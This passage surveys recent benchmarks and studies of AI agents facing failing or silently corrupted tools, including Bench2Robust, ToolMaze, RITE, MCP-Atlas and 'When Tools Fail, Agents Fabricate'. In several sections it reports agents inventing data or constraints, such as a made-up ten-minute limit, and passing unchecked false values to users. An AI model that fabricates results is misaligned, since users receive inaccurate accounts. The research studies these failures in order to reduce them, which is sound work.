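Yang fitted this formula to a published result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. An agent solved 76.1% of the problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The formula matches the published result if $p_1$ is only 11.3%.

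The good fit is weak evidence, because one adjustable number can always match one result. The problems left after a first failure are also the hardest ones, so later attempts would succeed less often even if no failure were on record. Yang reports figures for an agent, USEagent, that started afresh on each attempt: 33.2% on the first attempt and 49.5% within five. The same formula then gives a $p_1$ of about 7%. Success can therefore drop steeply after the first attempt without any failure on record, and it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the other agent's drop came from its record.

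### Predicting live scores from recorded steps

If gold-history accuracy were a good measure of $p$, agents that score well on recorded steps should also do well live. Researchers have tested this mainly with agents that operate phones using screenshots.

In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch between the two tests to the agent's history. A gold history contains the expert's screen and action at each earlier step, while the history in a live run contains the screen the agent reached, the action it chose and the reasoning it wrote. The two histories therefore differ even when the agent has made no mistakes.

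They built a test that lies between the two. In this own-history test, the agent works through a recorded task with its own actions and reasoning in the history, and the test ends at the first action that does not match the recording. They compared scores on this test and on two conventional gold-history benchmarks with scores on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 live phone tasks. They used $R^2$, the share of the variation in live scores that a straight-line fit explains. $R^2$ was 0.934 for the own-history test, 0.470 for AndroidControl-High and 0.398 for GUI Odyssey.

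The figure of 0.934 is probably too high. The paper's main results give both scores for eleven agents. Across all eleven, $R^2$ is about 0.60 for progress through the task and 0.49 for tasks completed, so the published figure presumably comes from fewer agents.

Lu, Ye and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in several ways on the same recordings. "Progress" is the average percentage of a task that the agent completed in the own-history test.

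| Training | Progress | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Imitation of the expert | 17.0% | 21.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with gold histories | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with own histories | 30.6% | 30.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with own histories | 32.4% | 34.0% |

Reinforcement learning with gold histories helped the agent complete about one more AndroidWorld task out of 116, and reinforcement learning with its own histories about 18 more. The second method also differed in rewarding actions for the steps they led to. When the agent chose a wrong action, the training software substituted the expert's action and moved to the expert's next screen, so the agent never trained on the screens that follow an error. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the new reward or from practice with the kind of history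 it produces itself.

A later study, *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), supports the general finding but reports a smaller difference. It compared six models on static benchmarks and on AndroidWorld. It measured the share of steps that matched the recording, first with gold histories and then with histories that used the model's own output wherever it had been right.

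| Model | Steps matched, gold history | Steps matched, own history | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

$R^2$ was 0.48 with gold histories and 0.62 with the models' own histories, but with only six models, this difference could easily be chance. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking had the lowest gold-history score of the six, yet it completed four times as many live tasks as Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

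Qu and colleagues also found that accuracy declined gradually during a task, with no sudden collapse after a certain number of steps. From about the fifth step onwards, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking declined more steadily than that of two models specialised for screens. A reasoning model may be less affected by its past errors and still become less accurate as a task goes on.

These scores also show that $p^n$ can greatly underestimate live success when $p$ comes from a static test. GUI-Owl-32B matched 71% of recorded steps and completed 67% of live tasks. The formula assumes no repair, so it would give 67% only if the average task took 1.2 steps, and phone tasks take several. The benchmarks contain different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But a step that differs from the recording is often not an error, since several routes may lead to the same screen, and a live agent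 that opens the wrong menu can usually go back.

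## The same tasks with working and failing tools

Comparing a clean run with a run of the same tasks in which some tools fail shows what the failures cost. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, write this cost as

$$V^{\pi}_{P_0} - V^{\pi}_{P_h}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, or how it chooses its next action from what it has read, and $V$ is its score. The tools respond according to $P_0$ when they work and $P_h$ when they are unreliable. Only $P$ changes, whereas in the travel-planning study $\pi$ changed as well.

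The difference in success between working and failing tools includes indirect effects of the failures. For example, a retry lengthens the record and uses up steps, so the same failures lower success more under a strict step limit.

A score from the failing run alone is hard to interpret. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that breaks live tools at chosen points in a task, for example with a timeout or an expired session. Qwen3-235B had a recovery rate of 88.1%, compared with 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Qwen's answers were the second least complete of the nine models tested, and Claude's were the second most complete. Without a run of the same tasks with working tools, we can't tell how much the failures lowered either model's performance.

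### How Bench2Robust breaks a tool

The most detailed experiment of this kind is Bench2Robust, which Chen and colleagues at Amazon published in August 2026. Their wrapper, the software between the agent and its tools, handles each call in three steps:

1. It checks whether the tool is blocked for the whole task. If so, it returns a failure message and does not run the tool.
2. It checks two limits. A task can have at most five random failures, and a tool can fail at random at most twice in a row. Once a call would exceed either limit, the tool runs normally.
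3. Otherwise it draws an outcome at random, with a 60% chance of a clean response and a 40% chance of one of nine failures. Of these, only the silent ones let the tool run.

| Failure | Chance per call | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 6% | A message that the request timed out after 30 seconds |
| Rate limit | 5% | Error 429, too many requests |
| Server error | 5% | Error 500, 502 or 503 |
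| Malformed response | 4% | Garbled output |
| Login error | 3% | Error 401 or 403 |
| Changed interface | 3% | A message about an unknown or missing field |
| Partial data (silent) | 5% | A normal response with important fields empty |
| Stale values (silent) | 4% | An old status, such as "pending" for a delivered order |
| Factual error (silent) | 5% | Values that are wrong by 10% to 25% |

At a 40% failure rate, fewer than one in a hundred tasks with ten calls would have no failures. However, retrying is worthwhile because the limit on consecutive failures means that the third attempt at a call always works unless the tool is blocked.

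Random failures alone do not determine what the agent ought to do. An agent that retries blindly may look skilful because the fault happened to clear, while one that sensibly switches tools may run into a second fault. Chen and colleagues therefore assign each task to one of three scenarios:

- **Retrying works.** No tool that the task needs is blocked.
- **A switch is needed.** The wrapper blocks one of two equivalent routes for the whole task, so the agent has to find the other.
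- **Nothing works.** The wrapper blocks every route, and the agent should stop and pass the problem on.

The retail tasks also include five alternative tools written for the study. For example, if the tool that looks up a product by its number is blocked, the agent can search by name instead. The third scenario was used only in training, because the benchmarks' graders give no credit for stopping correctly. The published scores therefore measure recovery on tasks that still have a solution.

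### Similar clean scores and very different drops

Chen and colleagues tested seven open models on ten sets of tasks. Nine sets were customer-service conversations, and the tenth was BFCL's multi-turn tasks. In 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, scores were 1.8 to 46.7 points lower with failing tools than with working ones. In the other, Qwen3-8B scored 6 points higher, but the set had only 50 airline tasks, so the difference is within the noise.

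The table shows pass rates for four of the models on four of the task sets, first with working tools and then with failing tools.

| Model | Retail (473 tasks) | Airline (254) | Telecom (114) | BFCL multi-turn (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9% → 25.2% | 65.7% → 37.0% | 21.1% → 19.3% | 31.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% → 58.8% | 67.7% → 55.1% | 36.8% → 25.4% | 59.5% → 26.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.7% → 43.8% | 63.0% → 43.3% | 89.5% → 68.4% | 77.5% → 38.5% |
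| MiniMax-M2.5 | 71.0% → 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.3% | 91.2% → 71.1% | 81.5% → 54.5% |

The retail column is the best evidence that handling exceptions is a separate skill. All four models passed 71% to 73% of the tasks with working tools, but between 25% and 61% with failing ones. The scores with working tools were too close together to predict how the models would rank when tools failed.

The size of a drop also depends on the model's clean score. Qwen3-4B lost only 1.8 points on the telecom tasks because it failed most of them even when the tools worked. On BFCL, the large Qwen model lost nearly twice as many points as the small one, but each lost a little over half of its clean score.

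The first few failures caused most of Qwen3-4B's drop in success. In a separate test on 402 retail tasks, it passed 23.9% when a task could have up to three random failures and 21.9% when it could have up to seven. Its runs also shortened from 11.9 steps with working tools to 10.3 with failing ones. Recovery should take extra steps, so the model probably stopped early on many tasks that it could still have finished.

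### What advice and training recovered

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen3-4B. The first, which they call Bayesian Tool Memory, adds recovery advice to the agent's standing instructions. It lists alternative tools and gives rules, such as retrying a failed tool at least once and checking that a replacement returned every necessary field. It also includes an estimate for each pair of tool and error:

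$$\hat{P} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Apart from their starting values, $\alpha$ counts the earlier tasks that the agent completed after that tool produced that error, and $\beta$ counts those that it failed. The estimate is therefore the chance that the agent will complete the task, not the chance that a retry will work.

The second remedy is reinforcement learning on 937 retail tasks. For each task, half the practice runs had working tools and half had failures. The model had the recovery advice during training, but Chen and colleagues could remove the advice afterwards to see what the model had learned. They averaged five test runs on the 402 retail tasks, which they had not used for training.

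| Qwen3-4B | Working tools | Failing tools | Failing tools, with alternatives added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Recovery advice | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

The clean scores hardly moved, so the remedies did not simply make the model better at retail tasks. Advice alone closed 38% of the gap between working and failing tools, which suggests that the model could already make many of the repairs needed but did not choose them. In the travel-planning study, notes about errors closed only about 8% of GPT-3.5's gap, perhaps because exceptions caused only part of that gap or because the agent's own notes were vaguer than this advice.

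Most of the benefit came from the fixed parts of the advice. On the full set of 1,339 retail tasks, the rules and the list of alternatives raised the pass rate from 23.2% to 33.7%, while the estimates alone raised it to 24.9%. All three together raised it to 37.8%, or 41.6% when Chen and colleagues updated the estimates after every task. The updates used the benchmark's pass-or-fail result for each task, which a deployed agent would often not have.

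The advice helped most with timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses, where it raised the pass rate by 18 to 25 points. It lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points for factual errors, although reinforcement learning more than made up for this. Recovery also takes more tokens. With failing tools, the model used about 70,000 tokens per task with neither remedy and 117,000 with both.

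More than half of the original gap remained even with both remedies. Chen and colleagues trained each model only once, so how much reinforcement learning helped is less certain than how much the advice did. The gains were smaller outside retail, at 9 points on airline tasks, 5 on BFCL and almost nothing on telecom.

### Failures that leave the task solvable

Tian and colleagues' benchmark, ToolBench-X, supports the idea that agents often fail at tasks they could still complete. Its 1,106 tasks use artificial tools, and the researchers checked automatically that every broken version still had a route to the right answer. They broke the tools in five ways:

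- the documentation no longer matches the tool
- the agent's call loses or changes an argument on its way to the tool
- the tool crashes or times out
- the result arrives in an unexpected format
- several sources give incomplete or conflicting results.

The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks with failing tools. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%. On average, the models solved 58% of tasks with an unexpected format but only 26% of tasks where the call changed on the way. When the call changes, the agent may have written it correctly and still have to work out why the response doesn't match it.

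On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored about 35 to 50 points higher with the original tools than with the broken ones. Tian and colleagues then let the agents that had failed try again. Ten more rounds of tool use added 3.5 to 11.5 points, whereas a short hint about what was wrong added 25.5 to 35.5. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 52.0% with the extra rounds and 84.0% with the hint. Tian and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is diagnosing the fault.

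This is persuasive, but the hint may have allowed more retries as well as helping with diagnosis. Without a hint, the agents' instructions allowed only one retry of a failed tool. Each run was also limited to ten rounds, with one action per round. A typical task needs four tools and a final answer, which leaves five rounds for repairs.

Failures also lower scores when an agent can easily retry and has many steps to spare. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on filling gaps in course timetables while the software rejected each tool call with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Scores were noticeably lower at 0.1 and lower still at 0.3, especially on timetables with many gaps or many misleading options. The model takes about 156 steps on an average task, so even at 0.1 it would meet roughly 15 rejections, but the limit of 600 steps leaves more than enough to repeat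 those calls. However, some of the tools have their own usage limits. If rejected calls count towards those limits, even an agent that retried every time could not fully make up for the failures.

### Damage at different stages of a call

In a long task, an early failure can cause later mistakes. To measure the effect of a failure within one call, *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave seven models tasks that need only a single tool. It damaged one stage at a time, at three levels of severity, and produced 15,456 results, including runs with no damage.

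| What the researchers damaged | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| The running of the tool or its status messages | 68.8% |
| The content that the tool returned | 45.5% |

Interpreting a damaged response was much harder than choosing a tool whose name had changed, which was fairly easy. A one-pass test would miss the two largest drops in this table. Average success fell to 86.9% under light damage, 72.4% under medium damage and 49.1% under heavy damage.

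Some of these tasks may no longer have had a solution. In the hardest category, where information was missing from the response, the models succeeded in 14.2% of cases. A person who checked 20 heavily damaged responses could recover all or part of the answer from only seven. Grading still required the original answer, so an agent that correctly reported that the information was missing would have failed. The heavy setting therefore overstates how badly the models recover. ToolBench-X avoids this problem by guaranteeing that its tasks have a solution.

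Zheng and colleagues also damaged two stages at once. At medium severity, average success was 44.8%, compared with 62.1% under the more harmful of the two kinds of damage alone. If the two acted independently, their separate averages would imply about 55% success, so the combination did some harm beyond their separate effects. At heavy severity, the same estimate gives 21% and the models scored 20.0%, so there was almost no extra harm.

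### How often real tools fail

Chen and colleagues describe their 40% failure rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail. They also tried lower rates on the 402 retail tasks. The table's second column assumes ten calls per task, and its last row gives the averages from the earlier clean runs.

| Clean responses | Ten-call tasks with no failure | Qwen3-4B, no remedy | Qwen3-4B, both remedies |
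|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 21.6% | 43.8% |
| 80% | 11% | 35.3% | 56.0% |
| 90% | 35% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| 95% | 60% | 53.2% | 62.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

One failure in every twenty calls still cost the untreated model about 11 points, but with both remedies it lost less than two. A simple formula helps to extend these results to lower rates. Let $S_0$ be the clean score, $f$ the failure rate and $q$ the chance that one failure ruins a task that would otherwise have succeeded. Over ten calls,

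$$S(f) = S_0(1 - fq)^{10}$$

The untreated scores fit values of $q$ between about 0.26 and 0.38. With these values, the model would lose about two points at a failure rate of 1%. This estimate is rough because tasks vary in length and some of the loss may come from blocked tools, which do not depend on the random failure rate.

Measured failure rates for real tools are hard to find, but *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), a study of agents in everyday use, gives one for a single kind of error. Of 47,828 shell commands, 709 (1.5%) returned a message about faulty syntax or quotation marks. Of the 426 that failed with a parsing error, 306 had been valid until other software changed them before they reached the shell. In ToolBench-X, models handled this kind of fault worst. The total failure rate must be higher than 1.5%, because this figure excludes timeouts, outages and commands that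 changed without any error message.

Real failures also come in different patterns. Bench2Robust draws each random failure independently, so a 5% failure rate per call affects about 40% of ten-call tasks. If the failures instead came from outages that stopped every tool for a whole task, the same rate would affect only 5% of tasks, but would probably cause nearly all of those tasks to fail.

Some of Bench2Robust's random failures also clear more easily than real ones. A simulated login error or interface change may disappear on the next call, whereas an expired password would keep causing failures. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) examines error messages from 150 popular tool servers. Of 67 suggested remedies for login problems, 62 involve changing a configuration, visiting a web page or typing a terminal command, which an agent may be unable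 to do. *MCPToolBench++* (2025) lists similar obstacles among real failed calls, such as a missing browser. Bench2Robust's blocked tools model these faults better than its random errors do.

Tests on live servers give an idea of how much ordinary tool failures lower success. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks that use 36 real servers, where rate limits and temporary errors occur naturally. A language model then identified the main cause of each failed task. In 10.3% of failed tasks, the main cause was that the agent repeated the same call, went round in circles or gave up after a tool returned an error. Multiplying this by the share of tasks that failed gives about 3.6% of all tasks for the average model.

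The newest models in the fault-injection experiments above are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. MCP-Atlas also covers the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Tasks failed | Failures mainly due to an unrecovered tool error | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 49.9% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.4% | 12.9% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.4% | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.7% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
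| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.2% | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 12.0% | 2.5% |

Each new OpenAI model failed fewer tasks because of tool errors than the one before. Claude Opus 4.7 failed more tasks for this reason than its predecessor, even though it passed more tasks overall, so models have not improved steadily at recovering from tool errors. The strongest models failed much more often because they misunderstood the task or combined results incorrectly than because of tool errors.

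These shares probably understate how much unreliable tools lower success. If a tool fails without returning an error, the failed task might be counted as a fault in the agent's reasoning. Bandi and colleagues also chose stable, well-documented servers and pinned their versions. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, points out that most studies select servers that work, either by taking popular ones or by repairing them until they start. An agent that picks its tools from a public registry would probably meet more failures than the agents in MCP-Atlas did.

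## Error messages and silent wrong answers

An agent has to notice a failure before it can do anything about it. Roughly,

$$P(\text{recovery}) = P(\text{detection}) \times P(\text{right response} \mid \text{detection})$$

An error message makes the first factor close to 1, because the agent only has to read it. A list that stops after two flights gives the agent no obvious reason to do anything except pick one of them. (The formula is rough because an agent sometimes repeats a call for another reason and recovers by luck.)

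### The same tasks with explicit and silent failures

Zhu and colleagues built ToolMaze to compare the two cases. It has 400 base tasks and 270 simulated tools, most of which always give the same output for the same input. To create each task, a language model first arranged some tools in a dependency graph, which shows when one call needs another's output. Software then listed every valid route through the graph, and a language model wrote the user's request last. The benchmark therefore has a complete list of the ways around a broken tool.

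The calls in 100 of the tasks form a single chain with no alternative route. The other 300 tasks have alternative routes, ranging from one replaceable step to several branches in a task of about 11 calls.

ToolMaze runs each task once with working tools and once with each of four kinds of failure (explicit or silent, and transient or permanent), for a total of 2,000 test cases. It fixes the failures in advance so that every model gets the same bad response, whereas Bench2Robust draws its failures at random. If several tools can do the same step, the first one the agent calls fails and the others keep working. To pass, the agent must retry after a transient failure and switch tools after a permanent one. If a permanent failure leaves no alternative, the agent must stop and report the problem.

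A language model wrote the silent failures and was told to make them detectable by common sense or basic logic alone. Examples in its instructions include a city temperature of −50 °C, a stated count of ten items above a list of two, and the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing.

The table shows task completion rates for four of the nine models, with a standard prompt and with one that warns about failures.

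| Model and prompt | Clean | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.75 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warning | 76.25 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.75 | 25.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.25 | 59.75 | 30.0 | 6.75 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warning | 68.75 | 65.25 | 42.5 | 43.25 | 34.0 |
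| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, standard | 69.75 | 68.0 | 34.75 | 12.0 | 9.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warning | 68.0 | 71.25 | 46.75 | 25.5 | 19.75 |
| GLM-5.1, standard | 75.75 | 60.0 | 32.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.1, warning | 74.75 | 66.25 | 37.0 | 14.75 | 17.0 |

With the standard prompt, Claude completed 308 of the 400 tasks when the tools worked and 23 when a tool returned a transient silent failure. Repeating the bad call once would have produced the right value in each task.

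Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only in the runs with failures. Each model's two clean scores therefore seem to come from repeats of the same test, and they differ by up to 2.5 points. For the same reason, ToolMaze can't show whether the warning causes false alarms when the tools work.

### What the warning changed

The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the request and to take every fact from a tool call. It forbids the agent to replace a tool's result with its own knowledge. This rule is a sensible guard against made-up facts, but it also gives the agent some reason to accept an absurd temperature. The other prompt keeps the rule but warns that tools may return unexpected data and tells the agent to consider whether each result is coherent. It adds that other combinations of tools may work, and that the agent should stop and report if a step is impossible.

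The warning helps models respond to failures as well as detect them. Claude's success under explicit transient failures rose from 49.0% to 75.5%, even though the error message was already present without the warning, so the gain must come from responding to it better. Permission to stop also matters. On single-chain tasks with an explicit permanent failure, where stopping is the right outcome, Gemini's success rose from 9% to 60%.

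Even so, success rose most in proportion on tasks with silent failures. With the warning, Gemini completed more than six times as many tasks with transient silent failures as it had without it, and did slightly better on them than on tasks with explicit permanent failures. Evidently, it could detect many silent errors when told to look for them.

Zhu and colleagues measure the remaining difference with a recovery rate, which counts only runs in which the agent met the fault. With the warning, the nine models recovered from 81.4% of explicit transient failures and 27.7% of silent ones. For permanent failures, the rates were 38.1% and 17.6%. The gap averages 37 percentage points and is smaller for permanent failures, partly because agents recover from those less often even with an error message. In relative terms, making a failure silent cut recovery by about two-thirds for transient failures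 and just over half for permanent ones.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how many silent failures the agents detected. If they detected every explicit failure and responded equally well to every failure they detected, they caught about 34% of the transient silent failures and 46% of the permanent ones. ToolMaze does not measure detection directly. In one published example, a model identifies the data as corrupt but calls the next tool anyway.

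### Model size

Zhu and colleagues also plotted the scores of six open models against their size. For every tenfold increase in parameters, clean success rose by 17.85 points, 3.66 times the 4.88-point rise in recovery. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that may need its own training.

Six models are too few to support a precise ratio, and they differ in developer and generation as well as size. The two Qwen3.5 models allow a better comparison. The larger has about 11 times as many parameters, but with the standard prompt its clean success rate was only 42.0%, against 41.5% for the smaller, and their average recovery rates were practically the same. Bench2Robust's retail results are better evidence that recovery is a separate ability.

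### Noticing a fault and repairing it

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured detection separately from recovery. The experiment ran six models on 24 multi-turn tasks from BFCL and injected at most one fault into each run. A different language model then read the affected call, the tool's response and what the agent wrote next. Without knowing whether there had been a fault, it judged whether the agent had treated the response as a problem.

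| Fault | Runs in which it occurred | Noticed | Same final state as a clean run | Same tool called 3+ times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | – |
| Timeout | 99% | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 71% | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.47 |
| Renamed argument | 74% | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.85 |
| False value (silent) | 97% | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.56 |

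The missing-tool and renamed-argument faults could occur only if the agent called the affected tool, and Kraishan excluded the runs in which it didn't call that tool. The three explicit faults need different repairs, yet agents noticed them at almost the same rate. This suggests that the agents were reacting to the presence of an error message.

The first row shows that agents reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong. If they raised false alarms at the same rate in the other runs, then among the cases without a false alarm, they noticed the fault in about 44% of the silent ones and 88% of the explicit ones.

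The final-state measure compares only what the agent changed in the simulated environment. An agent that reads a false share price and reports it to the user passes because it has changed nothing. By this measure, a false value did almost no harm. The measure would also hide a small effect, because even two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered recovery.

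When agents repeated a call, they usually changed the arguments. They made three or more identical calls in a row in less than 2% of runs with a fault, so these models rarely got stuck the way the smallest SmolLM2 models did.

When Kraishan compared runs with the same kind of fault, noticing the fault was associated with better recovery, though the link weakened after also allowing for differences between models. The overall rates obscure this link: agents reached the clean state in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they did not. These rates are misleading because the silent fault was both the hardest to notice and among the least damaging to the final state.

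Three of the six models were reasoning versions of the other three. They noticed faults 9.3 points less often than the others, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally well. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it, which may have lowered the rate at which the reasoning models were recorded as noticing faults.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports a different effect of reasoning. When the same agents acted without first writing out their reasoning, the share of runs with a false answer rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Writing out its reasoning gives an agent a chance to question a result, though a model trained to reason at length does not always do so.

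### A false value in a shopping agent's record

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) started every model from the same records of real e-commerce workflows, such as choosing products to recommend or planning a live sales broadcast, each cut off partway through. The agent received one of three versions of a record, which differed only in whether a single result was the correct value, a plausible false value or an explicit failure. It then continued by itself with the tools. The test is a gold history with one controlled error, followed by a dynamic evaluation.

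Across 167 such sets and ten models, success was 72% to 83% with the correct value, 51% to 56% with the explicit failure and 28% to 40% with the false value. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with false values, at 40.3%, down from 76.5% with correct ones. These rates are probably too low, because the language model that graded the answers was strict. It accepted 69 of 100 sampled answers, while most human reviewers accepted 89. The same model graded all three versions, so the differences between them are more reliable.

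The agents noticed only 21% to 34% of the false values, well below Kraishan's 58.8%, but the definitions of noticing differ. RITE required the agent to identify the problem and act on it. By this standard, the agents noticed only 47% to 59% of the explicit failures.

The errors were designed to be repairable by calling the original tool again, which was meant to give access to the correct value. Agents called it again in only about 9% of the runs with a false value. Of those 147 runs, 87 recovered the correct value and 60 got something else. When agents had noticed the error, they succeeded in 65.5% of runs if they called the original tool again and 38.7% if they did not.

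Some agents recovered the right value but still answered wrongly. One agent, asked to find the last comment in a broadcast, corrected a false time interval and fetched the right comments, but then invented a ten-minute limit that made it choose the wrong comment.

### Silent failures in real tools

All of these faults are artificial, but working tools can also fail silently. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for examples in ToolUniverse, which connects agents to scientific databases and software. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases covering 15 resources.

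Most were omissions. The website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows how likely each peptide is to kill microbes, but the database's API leaves this out. The API for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, reports which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper that passes the response to the agent drops that field. In both cases, the agent receives a valid record with no sign that anything is missing, and calling the tool again would return the same record.

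Of the 91 failures, 52 occurred in the interfaces and 25 in the wrappers. A few occurred because the agent itself misinterpreted information, for example by treating a measure of statistical significance as a general confidence score.

The audit shows that silent failures exist, but 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate, because the researchers tested only the likely problems that a language model had found in the documentation. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) ran an automatic checker on a broader sample of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. The checker flagged 0.80% of them, including error messages inside responses that the software had marked as successful. Some flags may be false alarms, and the checker misses many kinds of error, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

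### Whether there was anything to notice

Zhu and colleagues blame their results on agents' "over-trust" in corrupted outputs. That is a fair criticism only if the agent had some evidence that the output was wrong. A flight search shows how much this can vary:

| Where the evidence is | Example | What a careful agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| In the response | The search reports ten flights but lists two | Spot the mismatch |
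| Elsewhere in the record | The user asked for 8 March and the flights leave on 9 March | Compare the dates |
| Behind another call | One fare is 20% too low | Check another source |
| Out of reach | The only provider returns last month's fares, undated | Tell the user where the fares came from |

ToolMaze provides the strongest evidence for over-trust because its rule limits the faults roughly to the first two rows. The rule appears to have worked, since Panthi and Abdelfattah's checker flagged 79.6% of the silent faults in ToolMaze's harder tasks. However, the checker had an advantage over the agents because it had learned from normal responses in other tasks. An earlier version that used only the tools' published formats caught 55% and also flagged 18% of good responses.

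The software created Kraishan's false values by changing a number by 20% to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is plainly wrong, but a share price that is 30% too low may look ordinary. Some of the 41% of false values that agents missed may therefore have been impossible to spot without another tool call.

RITE leaves out outdated values because the agent would have no evidence that they were old. Bench2Robust includes them, so some of its silent failures may be undetectable. RITE's own examples can be difficult to judge too. In one, the record of an article that a user had read at length had the label "Pet/Cat" instead of "Finance/Stocks". GLM-5.2 concluded that the user was interested in pets and recommended cat litter. No tool response contradicted the label, but the request mentioned the user's interest in news about CATL, a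 battery manufacturer, and in earning extra income with AI, so a careful agent would have found the label odd.

Incomplete data are even harder to detect. In an example from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a tool returned half of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the correct figure was 48,750. The paper classes such answers as fabrications, but the agent had correctly added the rows it received. It wrongly assumed that it had the whole table, and it could have discovered the mistake only if something else had indicated the table's length.

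The paper also reports a test that changed only what the faulty call returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable.

These differences in evidence may help explain why warnings work in only some experiments. ToolMaze's warning pointed out errors that an attentive reader could see and included instructions for handling them. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, an instruction never to invent data cut false answers from 15% to 6% when a tool denied access. The instruction did not reduce false answers when data was truncated (38% without it, 40% with it), because an agent cannot report missing data it has not detected.

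Kraishan added a line asking the agent to check whether each result was what it expected. Detection of false values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. This test covered only two versions of one Claude model. In RITE, a longer instruction to question every result before using it made three models notice more errors and repeat more calls. Their success rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not rise.

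### The cost of checking every response

The simplest check is to make every call twice and compare the results. This doubles the number of calls, so a seven-day trip in the travel-planning study would need 44 calls, more than the 30-step limit allows. It also finds only transient faults, and it is dangerous for tools that take actions, such as `BookFlight`.

A second model can check the agent's work. The monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, on top of the agent's 11 steps. It raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. It did less for truncated data, where false answers fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor starts after an error has appeared, and in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault it never acted. Checking the answer against the tool's output also does not expose a total based on half a table,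 because the total agrees with the data the agent received.

Panthi and Abdelfattah's checker is much cheaper because it uses ordinary code. It learns rules from normal responses, for instance that a price is always positive or that one date always precedes another. When a response breaks a rule, the checker adds a note that describes the problem and lists tools the agent could try. On 80 ToolMaze tasks, these notes added 7% to the cost of running the agents. Having a language model review each call in advance added 498% and produced no clear improvement.

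With the notes, four models completed 28.1% of the tasks that had silent failures, up from 10.9%. In a separate test, notes that told the agent a result looked wrong but left out the list of tools gave no improvement.

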